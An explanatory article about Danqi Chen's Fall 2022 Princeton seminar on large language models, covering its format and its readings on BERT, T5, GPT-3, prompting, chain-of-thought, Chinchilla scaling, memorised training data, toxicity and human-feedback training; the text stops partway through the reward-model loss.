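# COS 597G "Understanding Large Language Models": Danqi Chen's Princeton seminar of Fall 2022

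## What was COS 597G, and how did its classes work?

COS 597G, "Understanding Large Language Models", was a graduate seminar in computer science at Princeton University in the autumn of 2022. Danqi Chen, who works on natural language processing (NLP, the use of computers to process human language), taught it. Alexander Wettig, then a doctoral student in her group, was the teaching assistant. The seminar covered large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. They have very many parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine their output. The class met twice a week from 7 September, and after the first two sessions students gave nearly all the lectures. Princeton still hosts the course page, which has the schedule, the reading list and the students' slides.

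Chen had finished her doctorate at Stanford four years earlier. According to her homepage, *Danqi Chen*, she is now an associate professor, co-leads the Princeton NLP Group, and spent the 2025–26 academic year at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Wettig completed his doctorate in 2026 with a thesis on choosing training data for language models. According to Chen's *Lab* page, he is now at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

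### Why 2022, and for whom

The reason for the course, according to its web page, was that LLMs had "utterly transformed" NLP in the previous three to four years. Google released BERT, the first model the class studied in depth, at the start of that period, in October 2018. In her opening slides, Princeton University's *COS 597G* (2022), Chen told students that the oldest paper they would read was four years old. Most of the others were from the past year or two, and some were a few months old.

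The general public still had little experience with these models. GPT-3, the best known, was behind a paywall and awkward to use, and OpenAI released the free ChatGPT only near the end of the semester (Michigan Public, 2023).

Chen expected students to have taken courses in machine learning and NLP, and to know standard NLP tasks such as classifying a text, translating it or answering questions about it. She also expected them to know the Transformer, the neural network design behind all the models in the course, in which every word's representation draws on the other words around it. According to the opening slides, students who did not know it had to learn it on their own. The course was for future researchers, but at least one undergraduate got in. Edward Tian, a Princeton senior, co-presented the first class on prompting.

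The course had a waiting list at the first lecture, and Chen warned that nobody could take the course without a slot to present. The final schedule lists 37 student presenters, each only once. Thirty-six presented in pairs, and one took half a session near the end.

### The basic ideas

Chen began with the narrow meaning of "language model", which is older than neural networks of this size. It is a model that assigns a probability to any sequence of words w₁, …, wₙ. By the ordinary rules of probability, that number breaks up into a chain of smaller predictions:

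P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. A model that can compute these probabilities can also generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, still works this way.

The course used the term more broadly, to cover three designs. Decoder-only models such as GPT-3 process text from left to right and predict what comes next. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole passage at once and fill in gaps. Encoder-decoder models such as Google's T5 process a passage with one part and generate a response with another.

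Size mattered as much as design, and Chen sorted the models of the day into medium-sized ones, with about 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and "very" large ones, with 100 billion or more. The second group included GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

People work with such a model in two stages, whatever its design. The first, pre-training, costs the most. The model learns from huge amounts of text, which needs no labels because the text itself contains the right answer for any word hidden from the model. The second stage adapts the model to a particular job. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples. BERT, for instance, could be fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled film reviews, with a small extra layer that turns its output into "positive" or "negative".

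The other route, prompting, leaves the parameters unchanged and relies on the wording of the input. *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that also uses film reviews. The prompt starts with an instruction, "Is this review positive or negative?", followed by several reviews with their correct labels and then a new review without a label. The model's continuation is its answer. When a prompt contains solved examples like these, the process is called in-context learning, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes as learning a task from examples in the context without any parameter updates.

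Fine-tuning in the usual sense requires a copy of the model and the computing power to train it, while prompting only requires a way to send the model text. In 2022, prompting was how most researchers outside the large companies could use a model of GPT-3's size.

### Four parts, 22 sessions

After the introduction, the schedule ran in four parts.

| Part | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| What are LLMs? | 3 | BERT; T5; GPT-3 |
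| How to use and adapt LLMs? | 6 | Prompting (two classes); in-context learning; calibration; reasoning; knowledge |
| Dissecting LLMs: data, model scaling and risks | 5 | Training data; scaling; privacy; bias and toxicity (two classes) |
| Beyond current LLMs: models and applications | 7 | Sparse models; retrieval; human feedback; code; images and text; guest lecture; AI alignment |

The course had 22 sessions, including the introduction, followed by project presentations on 5 December. Chen taught the introduction and the BERT class, and pairs of students gave the next eighteen lectures. The plan at the start of term included two guest lectures, but there was only one, by Alexander Rush of Cornell and the AI company Hugging Face. The last session combined half a lecture on alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people want) with open discussion.

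### From the reading to the discussion

Every student prepared for every class. The course page listed one or two required papers and up to five recommended ones, which the presenters could use for background. It also linked to a form with about three questions to answer before the lecture. The answers counted towards the participation mark, but under Princeton University's rules for the course they were not graded for correctness, and a student who made an honest attempt got the credit.

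For a Wednesday lecture, the work went like this:

1. By 11:59 pm on Sunday, the two presenters sent Chen their draft slides on Slack, the messaging service that the class used for nearly everything.
2. On Monday at 3:30 pm they met her for half an hour and went through the draft.
3. By 11:59 pm on Tuesday, everyone in the class had to have read the required papers and sent in answers to the questions.
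4. On Wednesday at 10:30 am the presenters lectured for 60 minutes, with questions from the floor.
5. For the remaining 20 minutes the class split into groups of four or five. They spent ten minutes on the open-ended question, then each group picked a leader to give a one-minute summary to the room.
6. Within a day, the classmates on reviewing duty sent in written feedback on the lecture, at least a page each, covering such things as its clarity, completeness and slides.

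Monday lectures followed the same pattern, with the meeting on the Friday before. The first pair had the least time to prepare. Chen asked for volunteers on 7 September for a lecture on T5 a week later.

Chen planned on three or four reviewers per lecture. The schedule lists four for almost every student lecture and five for the one on calibration, for a total of 77 reviews, or about two per student. She advised presenters to put a paper in context and explain why it mattered, without skipping the technical details. They also had to choose which experimental results to show, which is hard when a paper has dozens of tables.

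The weakness of this format is that the quality of a class depends on its two lecturers, who may have first encountered the subject only a week or two earlier. Their meeting with Chen was the main safeguard. The questions also helped, because the other students had at least tried to read the papers before the lecture. Chen kept the ungraded questions in COS 597R, the seminar she and Sanjeev Arora taught at Princeton in 2024, but debate panels replaced the student lectures.

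### An example: the questions on BERT

In the first lecture, Chen showed three sample questions for the BERT class, two factual and one open. The first factual question was what BERT's biggest improvement was over the original GPT of June 2018, a much smaller ancestor of GPT-3. According to her slides for the class, Princeton University's *Lecture 2* (2022), the answer is that BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, while GPT uses only what comes before. In "we went to the river bank", the clue to the meaning of "bank" comes before the word. But in "I need to go to bank to make a deposit", the clue comes after it, so a model reading from left to right has not seen it when it reaches "bank".

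Reading in both directions creates a problem for training, though, because a model that sees the whole sentence also sees the word it is supposed to predict. BERT was therefore trained to recover the missing words after 15% of them were hidden, as in "the man went to ___ to buy a ___ of milk", where the answers are "store" and "gallon".

BERT may have scored higher than GPT because it trained on more text, not because it read in both directions. The smaller version of BERT was the same size as GPT, but it trained on Wikipedia as well as the collection of books that GPT used. An experiment in the BERT paper gives stronger evidence that direction mattered. When the researchers replaced the gap-filling task with left-to-right prediction, the model did much worse.

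The second factual question was why BERT leaves 10% of the selected words unchanged. Of the 15% of words that the model has to predict, 80% are replaced with a special blank symbol, 10% are replaced with a random word, and 10% stay the same. In a text of 1,000 words, that comes to about 120 blanks, 15 random words and 15 unchanged words. The blank symbol never appears in fine-tuning, so a model that had learned to form good representations only at the blanks would be badly prepared for ordinary text. Because some of the words to predict look normal, BERT has to form a good representation of every word.

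Both questions check whether a student has read the paper closely, since the answers are in it. (By the day of the class Chen had changed them a little. The first now asked students to compare fine-tuning with the older approach of feeding a pre-trained model's output into a separate model for each task, and the second covered the whole masking scheme.)

The open question, which stayed the same, was whether BERT would still beat one-directional models if it were 1,000 times larger, and why the largest models so far were all one-directional. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger would have 340 billion, almost twice as many as GPT-3. Students had to reason beyond the paper because nobody had trained a BERT of that size.

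Chen's slides leave the space under this question empty, but the lecture offered material for an answer. BERT learns from only 15% of the words in each pass over a text, while a left-to-right model learns from all of them, and BERT did take slightly longer to train to a given standard. That is probably not enough of an explanation by itself, because ELECTRA, a later model that Chen covered in the same class, avoided this limit by making a prediction about every word while still reading in both directions. The better reason seems to be that a left-to-right model can write. It produces text by continuing it, so it can attempt any task that a person can put as a prompt, whereas BERT fills gaps and needs fine-tuning before it does much else.

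### Marks and projects

Participation made up 25% of the grade, presentations 30% and written feedback to classmates 5%. The remaining 40% was for a research project done in teams of two or three. Proposals were due on 14 October, before the class had covered scaling or human feedback, and the final paper was due on 16 December.

Chen suggested two types of project. A team could train or fine-tune a medium-sized model such as BERT, T5 or GPT-2 for a task of its choice. Or it could prompt a very large model, such as GPT-3 or OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, to find out what the model could do, where it failed and what risks it posed. The course offered some money for computing time and access to the large models.

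Anirudh Ajith, a member of the class, put the report and slides from one project on his website. *Dataset Distillation for LLMs* starts from the cost of training on a collection like Common Crawl, a scrape of the web that the project page puts at 541 terabytes. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a much smaller one that trains a model nearly as well. Researchers had developed methods for images, but the project concluded that these may not work for language models.

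No published paper is confirmed to have begun as a project in the course, but a few papers by class members are close to it in subject and date. Jane Pan and Howard Chen were both in the class, and their paper on in-context learning, written with Danqi Chen and Tianyu Gao, appeared in May 2023. It re-examines a finding from the required reading that models do almost as well when the examples in a prompt carry random labels. Pan and colleagues found that this holds for small models, but that correct labels matter more as models get larger and are given more examples. Such a study would have suited the second project type well, but Pan and colleagues thank the Princeton NLP group in their acknowledgements and don't mention the course.

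Tanushree Banerjee and Richard Zhu, also in the class, worked on detecting lies in the board game Diplomacy. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues date their first GPT-3 outputs to January 2023, a few weeks after the project deadline, so the paper could equally have continued a class project or started afresh. *InstructEval*, a comparison of ways to word prompts, seems slightly more likely to have started outside the class than in it. Three of its authors took the course, but Ajith and colleagues do not mention it, and Ajith's own project was the one on distillation.

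The best-known software by a member of the class, Edward Tian's GPTZero, originated outside the course. Tian became briefly famous in January 2023 for the program, which is for spotting machine-written text. Michigan Public traces his work on detection in autumn 2022 to Princeton's NLP lab.

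## What did students read about building, prompting and scaling language models?

Sixteen of the 22 sessions covered building and using language models. Their readings follow the shift from fine-tuning a model for each task, as researchers did in 2018, to writing a prompt instead, as many did by 2022. The later papers are about why prompting works and whether the largest models were worth their cost.

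### Three families of model

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their encoder-only model on a second task besides filling gaps. Given two sentences, BERT predicted whether the second had followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs it had, and in the other half the second sentence was chosen at random. This prepared BERT for tasks that depend on how two texts relate. In question answering, for instance, it takes a question and a passage and marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6, against 75.1 for a GPT of the same size, and the larger BERT averaged 82.1.

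An encoder-only model makes one prediction per input word, or one for the whole input. That suits classification and picking out answers, but not translation or summarising, which need new text. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues therefore gave T5 both an encoder and a decoder, and treated every task as producing output text from input text. A short prefix names the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5 should write "Das ist gut." Even a similarity score such as 2.57 becomes text, "2.6".

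T5's pre-training also removes 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), but each run of missing tokens leaves a single gap. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the model might get "Thank you ___ me to your party ___ week" and have to write "for inviting" and "last". Writing only the missing parts keeps the output short, so training takes less computation. Raffel and colleagues found that without pre-training, the same design scored 66.2 on GLUE instead of 83.3. Pre-training made almost no difference on English-to-French translation, probably because that task already had so much training data.

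GPT-3 is a decoder-only model that only predicts the next token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to do without fine-tuning, which needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task and can teach a model accidental patterns in a narrow dataset. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fitted in its input, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, which was a reason to expect more from larger models.

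The decoder-only family has since become the standard one. Two years after the seminar, Chen and Arora (2024) put BERT's missing-word prediction under "Survey of older ideas" in *Deep Dive into Large Language Models*. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on checking blockchain programs, describes large language models as predictors of the next token, which leaves out BERT and T5. This passing definition suggests that the term now usually means decoder-only models, though it doesn't show that people have stopped using encoders.

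### What do the examples in a prompt do?

The two sessions after the one on GPT-3 covered prompting methods that still involve some training. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) and *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) kept fine-tuning but phrased the task as a prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) and *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) left the model unchanged and trained only a short string of numbers that acts like extra words in the input.

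In-context learning involves no training, so it is not obvious what the model gets from the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by putting wrong answers in the prompt. They used six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, with two methods each. The "direct" method computes how likely each label is given the text, and the "channel" method computes how likely the text is given each label. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple choice. The study compared prompts with correct labels, prompts with labels drawn at random from the allowed ones, and prompts with no examples. Prompts with examples normally had 16.

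Nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points when the labels were random, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Random labels are sometimes right by luck (half the time if there are two options), so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from examples, kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

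Other changes did more damage:

- Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but at most 2 with the channel method.
- Listing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model the kind of text it will be given, the possible answers and the format. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one comes from pre-training. If so, in-context learning may fail on a task whose rule did not appear in pre-training.

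Correct labels can still matter. On one set of financial texts, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. The evidence is also most limited for GPT-3, which Min and colleagues could afford to test on only six datasets, and Pan and colleagues later found that correct labels matter more in larger models.

The session's other required paper offers a theory. Princeton University told students that they need not read it in depth and linked to a blog post instead. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one "concept". A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with, and it can do the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German",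 "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In symbols:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Suppose each example is ten times as likely under the concept "name, nationality" as under "name, occupation". If the two concepts start out equally probable, one example makes nationality 10 times as probable as occupation and three make it 1,000 times as probable, so occupation hardly affects the prediction.

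Prompts differ from ordinary documents, which makes in-context learning harder to explain. Real biographies, for example, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified artificial language, the model still reaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the abrupt transitions between examples remove. They also trained small models on synthetic text of this kind, and in-context learning appeared only when the text had underlying concepts.

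The theory fits the random-label result fairly well. The example texts are also evidence about the concept, so bad labels remove only part of the evidence. But the proof assumes labels that follow the right concept, so it doesn't predict how much random labels should reduce performance.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later papers that build on the Bayesian account. *AutoElicit* (2024) challenges the account with evidence that language models break a rule any Bayesian learner must obey in this setting. The rule is that the learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls in-context learning a core ability of these models, and the choice of examples the most critical factor in how well it works.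 That agrees with Min and colleagues that the example texts matter, but it doesn't settle how much the labels matter.

### Reasoning in steps

Question-and-answer examples were not enough for arithmetic problems, so Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer shows that 2 cans of 3 is 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to solve a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when given worked examples it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

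The gains on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, depended heavily on size:

| Model | Answer-only examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that was fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. The largest PaLM model beat that with eight hand-written examples.

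Wei and colleagues tested simpler explanations for why writing out the working helps. Having the model print a row of dots before answering didn't help, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from recalling relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on easy problems but hardly at all on GSM8K. The model therefore does seem to use the steps. The wording of the examples still mattered on some tasks. In a puzzle about tracking coin flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's.

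Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the gain without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, then fed all the text back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples reached higher accuracy, 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

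The method did not help with commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, one of the two commonsense tests, the apparent jump from 12.7% to 54.8% comes from the phrase used to extract the answer. With a different phrase, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning. The MultiArith gain is much more convincing because it remains when the phrase is changed.

*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* still reports the main finding, that asking for steps improves accuracy on multi-step mathematics and logic, especially in larger models. But users often no longer have to ask. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), developers often build this kind of reasoning into a model by fine-tuning it on instructions.

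### How large should a model be?

In her opening slides, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2022), Chen had asked whether the largest models always performed best. The scaling session gave a clear answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law, a formula for the model's prediction error, or loss:

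L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text increases. The constants come from the fit. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the compute budget limits the product of N and D.

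That formula is enough to compare two models from DeepMind:

- Gopher has 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations.
- Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

The formula is approximate enough to account for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal and put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, yet it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

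Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times as much each. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

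The result gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives 120 × N², and setting that equal to Gopher's training compute gives N ≈ 69 billion and D ≈ 1.4 trillion, almost exactly Chinchilla's parameter and token counts. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the same rule, its training compute would have been better used on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

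The large-scale evidence comes from only two models, and they differ in more than size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm, which Hoffmann and colleagues found to improve results. Still, the smaller runs support the same conclusion, and three methods of analysing them gave similar answers.

The Chinchilla rule remains a useful reference point, but developers no longer treat it as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed amount of training computation. The rule leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third of the training figure, so Chinchilla would use as much computation as its training took once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for users. If a model is widely used,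 making it smaller can easily be worth the extra training, so developers now train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio. *EfficientLLM* (2025) points to the same advantage in Chinchilla itself, which took less computation to fine-tune and ran faster than larger models of similar quality.

### The other technical sessions

The guest lecturer, Alexander Rush, spoke about training one model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a prompt. One of the readings for his session, *PromptSource* (2022), describes a shared collection of such prompts.

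| Session | Required reading | Subject or main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*; *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* | Automatic search can find good prompts; in fine-tuning, a prompt is worth hundreds of labelled examples on average |
| Prompt tuning | Li and Liang; Lester and colleagues | Training 0.1% as many parameters can rival full fine-tuning; the gap closes in models with billions of parameters |
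| Calibration | *Calibrate Before Use*; *Surface Form Competition* | Reordering the examples in a prompt can move GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on film reviews |
| Knowledge | *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*; *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* | How many facts a model can hold, and whether it can serve as a store of them |
| Data | *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* | A study of C4, T5's training text, whose filters dropped any page with a curly bracket or a listed obscene word |
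| Sparse models | *Switch Transformers* | A model can have over a trillion parameters but use only some of them for each token |
| Retrieval | *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* | A model can look up text as well as learn from it |
| Code | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Tests of Codex; a later version reached 63.1% on GSM8K with worked examples, above PaLM |
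| Images and text | *Flamingo* | Few-shot learning with images as well as text |
| Guest lecture | *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*; *PromptSource*; two others | Training on many prompted tasks helps with new ones; the collection had 2,052 English prompts for 170 datasets |

Sparse models and retrieval both complicate the Chinchilla calculation. Each token passes through only part of a sparse model, so the total number of parameters overstates the computation required, although Hoffmann and colleagues note that the advantage of sparsity seems to shrink in very large models. They also say that retrieval in effect let the model in the retrieval paper see about ten times as many tokens in training, and they take the model's success as a further sign that the field had underrated data.

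## What did the course teach about harms, human feedback and alignment?

Five of the 22 sessions covered harms, human feedback and alignment, all in the second half of term: one on privacy, two on bias and toxicity, one on human feedback and one on alignment. Alignment seems to have been a late addition. The outline in the opening slides does not include it, and the session probably replaced the second guest lecture Chen had planned.

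### Memorised training text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, even if it treats most of that text like new text. Many researchers had assumed that large language models would not reveal individual pieces of their training text, because the best models predicted it only slightly better than new text on average, and a model that had memorised it should do much better.

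The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-2, which had learned from public web pages, so the study exposed little that was not already online. The model generated 600,000 passages, and they picked out 1,800 that looked like copies. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the training data confirmed that 604 were. Much of this text was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 passages named people in text other than news stories, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details.

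Carlini and colleagues treat memorisation as more serious when fewer training documents contain the text. They call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if the model can produce it and at most k training documents contain it. For the spelling of a common word, k is very large and memorisation is not a concern. At k = 1, they found that GPT-2 had memorised the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one document. Memorising public information can also cause problems. For example, one person had put an address and phone number online as the contact details for a software project, and GPT-2 could repeat them in a completely different setting.

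Larger models memorised more. In a test on web links repeated many times within a single document, the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version, with 117 million, reproduced none. Qi and Wu, the students who taught the class, warned in *Privacy Concerns of Large Language Models* that this test covered fewer than 30 links, but they also showed larger studies of what makes a model memorise. If the pattern holds, the scaling that improves a model's predictions also makes it less private. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later showed that ChatGPT also emits memorised training text.

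One defence is to remove repeated passages from the training text, which, according to Qi and Wu, makes extraction much less effective. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but that left repetition within documents. Another defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single record changes the model much. Qi and Wu concluded that differential privacy "probably won't save the day". It tends to make the model less accurate, and it does not protect a secret that appears in many records.

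### Measuring and reducing toxic text

In the first class on bias and toxicity, *Bias and Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Perroni-Scharf, 2022) used "bias" for two problems. A system may be less accurate for some groups of people than for others, or it may associate groups with stereotypes. Toxic text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Researchers often measure toxicity with Perspective API, which automatically scores text from 0 to 1. If 3 out of 10 people would call a comment toxic, its score should be about 0.3.

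Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used this tool to measure how often ordinary text leads a model to write something toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. (One of Zhu and Perroni-Scharf's slides wrongly gives 10,000.) Five models then each continued every first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. A continuation counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

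When the prompt was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model, and was 50% for GPT-3. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-3's figure would mean a chance of about 2.7% per try. A service that answers millions of people would still produce a lot of toxic text at that rate.

Gehman and colleagues also compared ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. The last two columns give the chance of at least one toxic continuation:

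| Method | How it works | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 as released | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | Blocks a list of swearwords and slurs | 81% | 43% |
| Further pre-training | Trains the model on more web text, all of it non-toxic | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | 49% | 17% |

The word filter did little because people can be hateful in ordinary words. PPLM did best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. It also had only 10 tries per prompt, which probably makes its results look better than they should. Further pre-training worked well for such a simple method, which suggests that the training text is a large part of the problem. According to Zhu and Perroni-Scharf, 4.3% of GPT-2's training text was toxic, and more than 40,000 of the documents came from a forum that Reddit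 had quarantined.

The required paper for the second class, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), tried to use what the model had already learned about toxic language. Schick and colleagues first gave models a passage, asked, for example, whether it contained a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They checked the answers against Perspective API, which makes mistakes of its own. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, but the largest agreed with Perspective API 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5 87.3%.

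To change what a model writes, Schick and colleagues compute the probability of each possible next word twice. The second time, they put a sentence in front of the text announcing that it contains, say, a threat. A word that becomes more likely after this announcement is suspect, and its probability goes down:

Δ = p(word | text) − p(word | announcement, text)

new p(word) ∝ p(word | text) × e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative, and p(word | text) otherwise

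Suppose a word's probability is normally 0.02 but 0.05 after the announcement, so Δ = −0.03. With λ = 50, the method multiplies the word's normal probability by e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, which leaves about 0.0045 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger λ increases the penalty.

On 1,225 especially difficult prompts, the largest GPT-2 showed each of six undesired traits, such as threats and profanity, 39.4% of the time on average. The method cut this to 28.8% with λ = 10 and 17.6% with λ = 100. Human raters saw a similar relative drop on a sample of 100 prompts, from 25.2% to 12.7%, and found the text no less fluent. The method needs no extra training or word list, but it still leaves a good deal of toxic text.

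In *Mitigating Bias and Toxicity*, the lecturers Bhattacharjee and Ajith pointed out that the method judges each word only by what comes before it, so it might suppress "kill" in "It's easy to kill time when I'm with you" before the harmless meaning becomes clear. Their more serious objection to the whole approach was that toxicity detectors tend to give high scores to African-American English and to harmless mentions of minorities, such as "I'm a gay man". A recommended paper by Xu and colleagues found that models detoxified using such labels became worse at handling this kind of text, and that stronger detoxification widened the gap. Minimising the toxicity score can therefore make a model serve some minorities worse.

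### How human rankings become a training signal

Human feedback gives developers a broader measure of what people want than a toxicity score. Austin Wang and Howard Chen taught the class on this topic on 14 November. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Wang and Chen (2022) define misalignment as a training objective that does not capture what people want from a model. GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, but its users wanted it to follow instructions. With InstructGPT, OpenAI tried to close this gap using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would rank highly.

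The process had three stages:

1. For about 13,000 prompts, people supplied good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote four to nine answers each, and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. For about 31,000 prompts, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

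The second stage turns rankings into numbers by comparing answers in pairs. For a prompt x with K ranked answers, the loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r is the reward model's score, y_w is the better answer in a pair and y_l is the worse one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that y_w is better.

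Four ranked answers make six pairs. If the better answer in a pair scores 1 point more, then σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the pair's loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the worse answer scores 1 point more. If the four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the human ranking, three pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, for an average loss of about 0.21. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the gaps.

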